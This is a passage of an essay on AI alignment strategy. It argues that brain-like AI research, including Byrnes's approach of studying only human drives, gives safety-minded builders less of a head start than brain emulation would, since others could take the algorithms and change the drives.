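The essay's objection applies even more strongly to brain-like AI, because a brain-like AI project sets out to find the learning algorithms that an emulation project might reveal by accident. If the emulation project succeeded completely, it would produce a human mind. The brain-like AI project could stop halfway, with a powerful learning system that has no human drives, and its investors might be satisfied with that.

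Byrnes tries to avoid this by studying only the drives. Developers can build a capable AI without understanding the drives, so this research should do little to make AI more powerful. The essay's author agrees that the approach is probably safe but doubts that it will work, because people who avoid studying how intelligence works may never understand what keeps an intelligent mind's values stable.

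Even if the research on drives succeeds, a brain-like philosopher would probably have no head start. An upload's builders might have a year or two before anyone adapted their methods, because a competitor would first have to separate the brain's algorithms from the person. In a brain-like AI the algorithms are already separate, so anyone who obtained the code could immediately change its drives and enlarge its cortex. If understanding the brain's algorithms is easier than copying a brain, it is easier for competitors too. A team could study the drives and leave the learning algorithms alone, as Byrnes recommends for now, but it could not finish its philosopher until someone else had found those algorithms. By then, whoever found them might already be running an AI with drives they had chosen.
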